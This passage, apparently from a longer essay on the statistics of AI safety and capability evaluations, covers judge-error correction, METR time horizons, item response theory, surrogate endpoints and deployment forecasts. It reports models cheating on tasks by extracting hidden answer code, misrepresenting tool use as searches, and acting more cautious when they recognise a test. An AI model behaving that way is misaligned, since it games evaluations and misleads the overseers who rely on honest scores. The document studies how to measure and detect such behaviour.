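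The argument is therefore strong enough to support the claim that a large fall between similar models is real, if experts have checked some responses from both. It is too weak to support that claim for a three-point fall when nobody has measured the judge's errors on the new model.

### Certifying that a rate is below a limit

Sometimes a developer wants to show that a model's harmful rate is below a fixed limit, whatever the previous model's rate was. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, adapt the Rogan–Gladen formula for this purpose. They convert the limit α into a flagged rate, f + J·α, then subtract a safety margin that includes the uncertainty about the judge. With a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model whose true rate is at the limit, the model passes if its flagged rate is below:

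**f + J·α − 1.645 × √( F₀(1−F₀)/n + α²·s(1−s)/m₁ + (1−α)²·f(1−f)/m₀ )**

F₀ is the converted limit, f + J·α. Suppose the limit is 10% and the calibration set again has 100 harmful and 200 harmless responses. The converted limit is 11.7%, and subtracting the margin gives a threshold of 8.7%. The new model fails because its flagged rate is 9%, even though its corrected rate of 6.9% is below the 10% limit. If the developer had treated the judge's error rates as known exactly, the threshold would have been 9.3% and the model would have passed.

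The judge does not always help. Feng, Shen and colleagues derive a condition for when their test is more likely to pass a safe model than a test that uses only the experts' labels. It assumes a large random calibration set and an even larger set of judged responses:

**J² > [ α²·s(1−s)/p + (1−α)²·f(1−f)/(1−p) ] / [ p(1−p) ]**

The example's judge meets the condition when the true rate is 6.9% and the limit is 10%. If its specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.97, it would fail the condition, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge. The specificity needed is much higher for rarer harms. If the true rate is 0.5% and the limit is 1%, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 needs a specificity above about 0.998. The formula is only a rough guide at such low rates, because it relies on a bell-curve approximation that Feng, Shen and colleagues say can fail for rare events.

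They tested the method on two sets of toxic or hateful comments and on responses from a chatbot. It kept the rate of wrongly passing unsafe models near 5%, and with good judges it passed safe models more often than a test using only the experts' labels. PPI methods were usually even more powerful. All of these methods were much less powerful than a hypothetical test given the judge's exact error rates, so a larger calibration set may help more than a better formula.

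Feng, Shen and colleagues describe the 5% limit as a guarantee for finite samples, but their theorem adds an error term that shrinks only as the samples grow. With a small calibration set, the real risk could be higher than 5%. They also warn against using the same labelled responses to choose the judge and to measure its errors, because this makes the chosen judge look better than it is.

### How good are the trusted labels?

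All of these corrections treat the experts' labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. If the experts make mistakes, the developer will misestimate the judge's error rates. Suppose 10% of responses are harmful, and a single expert misses 10% of those and wrongly labels 2% of the harmless ones as harmful. If the expert's errors are unrelated to the judge's, a judge with a true sensitivity of 0.90 will appear to have a sensitivity of about 0.76. The corrected harmful rate will be 10.8%, which is the rate this expert would have reported after reading every response.

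On a fixed budget, a developer who has more people label each response can label fewer responses. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied this trade-off with simulated human ratings, based on real data sets about toxicity, chatbot safety and offensive language. The researchers also simulated two models, one that gave labels in the same proportions as people did and one whose labels had a known amount of noise. They varied the number of items and the number of raters per item to see when a statistical test could tell the models apart. The same question arises when a developer compares how well two AI judges agree with people, because judges also produce labels.

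For every data set, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one metric, almost always with more than ten raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters are often too few. But they add that the best choice depends on the goal. More items generally help more than more raters when the goal is to match the majority's label. Capturing the range of opinion requires more raters, because a majority label treats a six-to-four vote the same as a unanimous one.

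These simulations treated every rating as independent, although one person usually rates many items and may be strict or lenient on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) removed this assumption by resampling real raters along with their rating habits. On a set of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to compare majority-label accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The smallest sufficient set of ratings had one rater per comment. On a set of 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety, comparing the same metric took 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters per conversation.

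The right number of raters therefore depends on how the developer defines harm. A developer whose policy defines it precisely can start with one or two trained experts per response and ask others about the disputed cases. A developer whose definition depends on what people find offensive needs many more raters. The budgets above are for a comparison in which the researchers had randomly altered 30% of one model's labels. Detecting a difference of a few points in a judge's specificity would take a larger budget.

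An expert who knows which responses come from the new model, and expects it to be safer, may judge its borderline responses more leniently. The calibration set would then contain the same kind of bias that the developer is using it to detect. The developer can prevent most of this bias with little effort by removing the models' names and mixing their responses before the experts see them.

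## Converting test results to time horizons and common scales

Some evaluators convert the results of many tasks into one figure on a common scale, so that readers can compare models released years apart. The best-known example is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR uses it to judge how close models are to doing work such as AI research without human help, so people worry when it rises.

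### From success rates to hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length t is the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
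3. A logistic curve is fitted to the model's results, with two unknowns, h and β:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

4. The 50% horizon is h, because the chance is one half when t equals h. At an 80% chance the odds are 4 to 1, which gives:

**80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)**

The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In the fit, each task's weight is one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so large families of similar tasks do not dominate.

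Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks once each, 20 at each of five lengths. The table shows its results and the fitted curve, followed by a second fit with two more failures on the easiest tasks.

| Human time | Successes of 20 | Fitted rate | Successes, two more failures | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 19 | 95% | 17 | 91% |
| 16 minutes | 16 | 81% | 16 | 74% |
| 64 minutes | 10 | 50% | 10 | 47% |
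| 256 minutes | 4 | 19% | 4 | 21% |
| 1,024 minutes | 1 | 5% | 1 | 7% |

The first fit gives a 50% horizon, h, of 64 minutes and a β of 1.03, so the 80% horizon is 17 minutes. In the second fit, β falls to 0.87. The 50% horizon drops by 14%, to 55 minutes, but the 80% horizon drops by a third, to 11 minutes. If β were 0.5 and h were still 64 minutes, the 80% horizon would be 4 minutes.

The 80% horizon is also less certain, because it includes the error in the slope. If the errors in h and β are unrelated, then approximately:

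**Var(log 80% horizon) = Var(log h) + (1.39/β²)² × Var(β)**

With 100 unrelated tasks, the 95% interval in the first fit runs from 38 to 108 minutes for the 50% horizon and from 8 to 34 minutes for the 80% horizon.

METR's real tasks come in families, so Kwa and colleagues calculated their intervals with a bootstrap that resamples families, then tasks within them, then runs. The choice of tasks adds far more uncertainty than the variation between runs. METR reports on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. They found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all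 successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent given a task's length.

### What METR's intervals leave out

The bootstrap measures sampling error. It assumes that the shape of the curve, the human times and the rules for scoring an attempt are correct, so it does not measure mistakes in any of these, which are conversion errors.

One such mistake, a penalty on steep slopes in METR's software, made every fitted curve slightly too shallow until March 2026. A strong model succeeds at most tasks in the suite, so its 50% point lies near or beyond the longest tasks, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) reported that fixing the error lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The mistake had therefore exaggerated the progress from old models to new ones, and comparing two models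 would not have cancelled it.

The March post also tried other reasonable choices. Most of them lowered the 50% horizons of recent models:

| Source of error | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Included in METR's interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | often a factor of 2 either way | yes |
| Shape of the curve | up to 35% lower | no |
| Errors in the human times | perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% | no |

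At the top of the range, a new model that improved only on easy tasks could appear to have got worse on METR's headline measure, the 50% time horizon. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The same change almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

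A few tasks can also greatly change a model's time horizon. Excluding METR's public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to about seven hours, mostly because the model had scored highly on a few machine-learning problems among them. METR found no sign that the model had memorised these problems, and Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them.

The human times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of lengths estimated without a successful timing fall within a factor of four. Most of the longest tasks have only estimated lengths. When METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which raises the horizons of the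 strongest models. METR's rough correction for this made no substantial difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5, so the error inflates the most recent changes most.

Some problems with human times affect all models alike. On a few of METR's own software fixes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An "hour" of work therefore depends on who does it, but a constant factor cancels in the ratio of two models' horizons. METR's method also leaves out the time people spent on failed attempts, and the effect of this may not fully cancel. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks.

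### Results beyond the end of the suite

METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. No task in the suite is longer than about 30 hours, so the upper part of that interval depends on extending the curve past the data. When METR added the model to its tracker in May 2026, it also noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

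For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the scoring rule mattered more than the sampling error. In June, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

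| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The standard interval ends at 40 hours, so it excludes the other two estimates. Each rule also estimates a different quantity. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes tasks legitimately, which could understate its ability if it would have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts removes all the data on several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

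METR has since moved away from relying on this suite. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, AI models designed evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but the human completion times are again estimates. A horizon from a new suite can be compared with one from an old suite only if some models have taken both.

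### Is Claude Opus 4.5's horizon longer than GPT-5's?

In the January table, GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 214 minutes (95% interval 117 to 480), and Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes (170 to 729). The intervals overlap heavily, but the overlap does not show whether the two models differ, as with harmful-response rates.

Horizons vary by multiplication, so the natural comparison is the ratio of Opus 4.5's horizon to GPT-5's, which is 320/214, or 1.50. Dividing the width of each 95% interval on a natural-log scale by 3.92 gives standard errors of about 0.36 for GPT-5 and 0.37 for Opus 4.5. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the log ratio would be √(0.36² + 0.37²), or 0.52, and the 95% interval for the ratio would run from 0.54 to 4.1, so Opus 4.5's horizon could be anywhere from about half of GPT-5's to about four times as long.

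But both models attempted the same tasks, so they share some of the error, as models tested on the same prompts do. Kwa and colleagues say that the errors in different models' horizons are "highly correlated". With a correlation of r between the two errors, the variance of the log ratio falls by 2r × 0.36 × 0.37:

| Correlation between the errors | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 to 4.1 |
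| 0.5 | 0.73 to 3.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 to 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 to 2.1 |

The difference becomes significant if the correlation exceeds about 0.84. We can't tell from the published intervals whether it does, because METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model. A *joint* bootstrap would answer the question. Each repetition draws one set of families and tasks for both models, resamples each model's own runs, refits both curves and records the ratio. METR publishes its run data, so outside researchers could do this too.

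Even a joint bootstrap would assume that the task suite and the fitted curve are right. On METR's earlier suite, GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes and Opus 4.5's was 289, a ratio of 2.1. The revised suite kept most of those tasks, yet Opus 4.5's percentage lead fell by more than half. The January figures also predate the March correction. If that correction had cut Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left GPT-5's unchanged, the ratio would be only 1.2. The data favour Opus 4.5, but they do not establish how large its lead is and may not establish that it has one.

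METR is more confident in the long-run trend than in any single model's time horizon, because errors shared by all models barely affect the slope. Still, changing the task suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. One of the method's main authors wrote in a post for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

### Equal ratios and equal steps

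A tenfold rise in the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress, even though it looks the same anywhere on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time humans need to complete it. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly with the logarithm of time. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

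Their curves predicted results on held-out task families better than a METR-style straight line did on all 12 measures, though much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new estimate fell outside METR's original 95% interval. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are both well past the flat stretch, so it casts little doubt on the comparison between them. But nobody knows whether there is another flat or steep stretch beyond the current tasks.

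Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability without converting it into time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore measure general ability at software tasks well even where its conversion into minutes is wrong.

### Item response theory and Epoch's index

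Those abilities come from item response theory, which, like NIST's mixed models, estimates the difficulty of the questions together with the ability of the test-takers. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that a test-taker with ability θ passes an item is:

**P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))**

Here b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates able test-takers from less able ones. With an ability of 1, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5, the chance of a correct answer is 82%. METR's curve has the same shape but uses the time a task takes humans in place of an estimated difficulty.

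Estimating difficulty from the results lets researchers compare models that took different tests. Suppose model X scored 50% on benchmark A, and model Y scored 50% on benchmark B. A third model, Z, took both and scored 73% on A and 27% on B. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, Z's capability is one unit above A's difficulty and one unit below B's, so B is two units harder than A. Y is therefore two units more capable than X.

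The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, applies this idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the model behind it:

**score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))**

C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would leave the fit unchanged, and so would stretching the whole scale and adjusting the slopes to match. They therefore fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index uses the same approach with a different scaling and continuously updated data.

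Because the fit estimates everything together, adding a benchmark or model can change the estimated capability of every old model. If later results show that a benchmark was easier than it had seemed, the ratings that relied on it will fall. A comparison of two models should therefore use values from the same edition of the index. Subtracting last year's published value for an old model from this year's value for a new one mixes real progress with changes in the estimates.

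To draw each error bar, Ho and colleagues moved one model's capability estimate until the fit became 5% worse. The bar shows how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but it has no stated probability of containing the true value, and a reader cannot combine two bars into an interval for the difference between two models. This matters when comparing the ten most capable models, which were within about 0.2 units of one another.

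Ho and colleagues also fitted a conversion from capability to METR's time horizon in minutes, e^(3.69C − 4.58), with an R² of 0.85 on the logarithmic scale. An error of 0.1 in capability changes the converted horizon by a factor of 1.45. Applying the formula to five of the published capabilities shows what can happen to comparisons:

| Model | Capability | Converted horizon | METR's horizon (original suite) |
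|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

The conversion captures the growth since GPT-4 well, but it makes GPT-5's horizon 4.2 times as long as Claude Opus 4's. METR measured a ratio of 1.6. Differences in reasoning settings may explain some of the gap. Specialisation is another likely cause, because a single number for capability cannot represent a model's strength in one area. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and METR's tasks are mostly about software.

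### Eight safety benchmarks and three scales

A single scale works even less well for safety. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study with the UK AI Security Institute, collected responses from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in all. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark, then looked for common factors in the abilities of the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%:

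- *Refusal strictness* covers three tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, including HarmBench. A test of whether models answer harmless requests that merely look harmful falls at the opposite end, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with two of the three.
- *Truthfulness* covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- *Contextual harm* covers AdvBench and a health benchmark. It has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

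A developer could therefore raise an average of such benchmarks by making a model refuse more requests of every kind. If the average contains three tests that reward refusal and one that penalizes excessive refusal, more scores will rise than fall. Reporting the scales separately would show the trade-off.

The evidence for the third factor is weaker. One of the two standard versions of a test for the number of factors supported only two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot cleanly decide between two and three. AdvBench and the health benchmark are also the only ones of the eight benchmarks that score responses by matching text strings. Models that phrase their refusals in unusual ways would do badly on both, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

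The study also tested how far evaluators can shorten a benchmark. An item is most informative when a model has an even chance of passing it, and the item's information grows with the square of its discrimination. The researchers chose 25 informative items for each factor and used them to predict the full-test scores of models left out of the calibration.

| Factor | Typical error, chosen items | Typical error, random items |
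|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 4.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Truthfulness | 4.1 points | 4.8 points |
| Contextual harm | 6.5 points | 6.7 points |

These tests rank a varied group of models well, with a rank correlation of 0.94 for refusal strictness, but they are much too imprecise to detect a change of a few points. If the errors for two models are independent, an error of 4.7 points for each gives a margin of 13 points on the difference. Some of the error probably cancels between successive versions of a model, but the study did not measure how much.

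For very short tests, choosing each item based on the model's answers so far works better than choosing items at random. With about ten items, this adaptive method had 18% to 34% lower error on three of eight benchmarks. By 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight.

Closely related models are hard to tell apart. A 40-item test distinguished 99.5% of the 8,911 possible pairs of models on at least one benchmark, but 24 of the 41 pairs it could not separate were versions or sizes of a model from the same company. Developers compare such pairs when they release an update.

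Item response theory can also flag a suspicious improvement. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on all prompts or only on some. A model that becomes cautious on only some prompts produces an unlikely pattern, such as passing hard items while failing easy ones. A check for such patterns caught at least 80% of these selective cases under every version of the instructions, while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. It caught only 35% of the models that were cautious on all prompts. Comparing a model's ability with its earlier value caught 84% of those. However, a real safety improvement would shift the ability in the same way, so this comparison cannot distinguish real progress from good behaviour put on for a test.

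### Linking error

The comparison of models X and Y depended entirely on model Z. If Z is half a unit worse at benchmark B than its general ability suggests, B will look half a unit harder than it is, and Y will look half a unit more capable than it is. Educational testers call this uncertainty in placing two tests on one scale *linking error*.

PISA, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds, faces this problem whenever it reports a trend, because each round replaces some of the questions. The shared questions link the rounds, but their relative difficulty drifts. Before 2015, PISA's basic calculation of the linking error divided the standard deviation of these drifts by the square root of the number of shared questions. If 50 questions drift with a standard deviation of 20 points, the linking error is 20/√50, or 2.8 points. Since 2015, PISA has instead rescored earlier results with the new difficulties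 and measured how much the resulting shifts vary between countries.

PISA then adds the linking error to the sampling error of each round:

**SE(trend) = √(SE_first² + SE_second² + linking error²)**

For reading between 2012 and 2015, the linking error was about 5.25 points. Suppose a country's average rose by 10 points and had a standard error of 2.5 in each round. The change would be a significant 10 ± 6.9 points if linking error were ignored, but including it gives 10 ± 12.4, which is not significant. Testing more pupils would not reduce the linking error, because it depends on the questions. It cancels out when two countries are compared within one round.

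The AI scales described here do not add such a term. Ho and colleagues leave it out of their error bars, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calculate a model's ability as if the item difficulties and discriminations were known exactly, although these are uncertain too. When they fitted HarmBench separately on two halves of their models, the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half kept only 76% of it in the other.

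METR avoids much of the problem by retesting old models. In January it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models from its original suite, so comparisons among those 14 need no linking term. Its bootstrap over task families also covers some of the error from changing the tasks. However, METR thinks the kind of task changed too, and the bootstrap doesn't cover that. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, METR joined the old estimates to the new trend.

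METR's table allows a rough estimate of the linking error. When the suite changed, the horizons of five models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 7% to 55%, with an average of 23%. The horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, so no single multiplier converts old horizons into new ones. Among the five newer models, the shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.15 on the logarithmic scale, part of which is noise from repeating the runs. This is much smaller than GPT-5's sampling error of 0.36. But if a joint bootstrap with a correlation of 0.9 reduced the error in a ratio of two horizons to 0.16, linking the suites would add an error of about the same size.

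The same problem would arise in the invented safety test if the developer had replaced all 500 prompts with a different kind before testing the new model. The developer could run many other models on both sets and adjust for the average shift. If individual models' shifts differ from that average by 2 points beyond sampling error, the standard error of the change is √(1.94² + 2²), or 2.8 points, and the three-point improvement becomes −3.0 ± 5.5. Running the old model on the new prompts removes the 2-point linking error and, if the prompts are unrelated and the models' results correlate as before, brings the margin of error back to 2.6 points. The developer has to do this while the old model is still available. METR could not re-test some models it had tested earlier because their developers had withdrawn them.

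## Checking test scores against outcomes outside the test

After all these corrections, the developer may be able to show that the new model's harmful rate is three points lower on prompts like the 500. That wouldn't tell readers whether people who use the new model will come to less harm. The test score is a proxy for that harm, and a proxy can improve while the outcome stays the same or gets worse. Medical researchers learned this from serious mistakes, and they have worked out when a proxy can stand in for an outcome.

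### What medicine asks of a proxy

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppress extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. It randomly assigned patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed to either the drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that after about ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they improved the proxy, which was the frequency of extra beats.

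Researchers call such a proxy a surrogate endpoint. Extra heartbeats did predict which patients would die, so correlation between patients is not enough. In 1989, Prentice proposed a stricter standard, which *Informed decision‐making* quotes: testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid way to test whether it affects the true outcome. The central condition is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect:

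**P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)**

So the drug should make no difference to survival among patients with equally few extra heartbeats. Encainide and flecainide did not meet this condition because they could cause fatal heart rhythms themselves. For AI models, the condition requires that two models with the same test score do the same amount of harm, however their developers trained them.

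The condition is hard to verify. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for planning trials, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives one reason: a single trial usually has too little statistical power. The criteria can also hold without a causal link, because something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* describes a resulting "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and patients with a better surrogate do better, yet the treatment harms them.

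Buyse and colleagues therefore proposed in 2000 to compare whole trials. Each trial gives one effect on the surrogate and one on the outcome, and the surrogate is good if its effects predict the effects on the outcome across many trials. Burzykowski and Buyse later added the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the outcome. This threshold was about 7.6 points for the fitted conversion described earlier, so a fall of three points would not have predicted a non-zero effect on the outcome.

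For AI, the equivalent of a clinical trial is a comparison of two models that measures both the change in test score and the change in harm. Kaur applies surrogate theory to AI tests but requires only that the proxy predict the outcome in the target population. That requirement is too weak, because extra heartbeats after a heart attack predicted death, yet some drugs that suppressed them increased deaths.

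### Novices in a biology laboratory

Written biology tests are a proxy for how much a model would help someone do dangerous laboratory work. In mid-2025 the results of these tests looked alarming. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Götting and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of questions correctly, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

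Hong, Kleinman and colleagues measured something closer to the outcome in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The companies' safety classifiers were off, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

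The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, a ratio of 2.1. That ratio falls within the interval, so the result does not rule out the doubling they designed the trial to find.

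The trial does exclude the percentage-point gain that the researchers had assumed. Combining the Wilson intervals for the two groups gives a difference between about −10 and +7 points, whereas the plan assumed +22. Because so few people succeeded, the trial offers some reassurance about how many more novices would succeed with AI, but much less about whether AI multiplies a small risk.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Using the pooled model mentioned earlier, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). This estimate makes large multiples unlikely, but it depends on a model chosen after the experiment and on treating these tasks as typical.

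Novices gain more from AI on written work than on laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), not a ratio of accuracies. AI made no clear difference on one of the tests, which asked for long answers about virology. The two studies used different people and tasks, so 3.4 and 1.4 do not measure the same quantity. Still, one would expect this contrast if written tests leave out much of what makes laboratory work hard.

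Hong and colleagues saw some of those difficulties directly. The AI models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used AI more were not detectably more successful at growing cells. Batalis similarly points out that a model that can find errors planted in a published protocol may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed.

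The trial used AI models that are now old. Participants began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only in the second half. A null result for those models is not evidence that later ones are harmless. The trial is also a single data point by Buyse's standard. Researchers would have to repeat it with newer models to learn whether higher scores on written tests lead to more help in the laboratory.

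### Forecasts compared with what happened after release

For everyday misconduct, a developer can make this comparison often, because it can see what its models do after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method that OpenAI uses to forecast misconduct in ChatGPT:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
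2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an AI judge label the reply for 20 kinds of misconduct, from hateful content to lying about tools.
4. After release, apply the same judge to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts for 15 of the 20 categories were within a factor of two of the observed rate, and the median error was a factor of about 1.5. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors occurred because the simulation did not reproduce the real system closely enough.

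Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor was about as accurate as simulation. The median error was again a factor of about 1.5, predictions for 13 of the 20 categories were within a factor of two, and the worst error was a factor of about five. The planned statistical test found no evidence that simulation was better overall (p = 0.66).

Simulation was more useful for predicting large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" test, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. System cards report scores from this kind of test. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall, for nine kinds of forbidden content over three model updates.

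| Change in the observed rate | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| By less than a factor of 1.5 | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

In three of the six large changes that the Challenging Prompts test missed, neither model had produced any extremist content in the test, so the test could not predict a direction. The bottom row is more relevant to the invented example, where the fall from 12% to 9% is a factor of 1.33. Neither method did much better than chance on changes that small. Some of the small changes may be noise, since rates often moved more from week to week under one model than they did between one model and the next.

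A test score and the outcome in real use can move in opposite directions. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the share of Challenging Prompts that led to forbidden sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, but the rate of such content in real use rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. That rise is too large to be sampling error.

In simulation, GPT-5.2 produced such content at a rate of 38 per 100,000 when it continued conversations from GPT-5.1's deployment, compared with 56 for GPT-5.1 itself. On conversations from its own deployment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 100. The new model may well have been stricter in the same situations, while the situations changed. Users may have asked for different things, or GPT-5.2's earlier replies may have led conversations further toward such content. A change in the simulation setup could also explain part of the gap.

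The study has some weaknesses as a check on forecasting. OpenAI improved the simulation and revised its forecasts after releasing GPT-5.4, though before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected errors in the comparison figures. The observed rates also come from an AI judge, so a type of harm that it misses would be absent from both the forecasts and the outcomes.

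Researchers outside the company cannot use its private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was about a factor of three, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. Errors were far larger for the kinds of misconduct most connected with AI agents' work, which the old conversations rarely contain. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 64% of the time.

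### Models that recognise tests

Models can often tell that they are in a test. Let q be the share of test conversations in which a model recognises this, h_R its harmful rate when it does, and h_U its harmful rate when it does not. The measured rate is:

**measured rate = q·h_R + (1 − q)·h_U**

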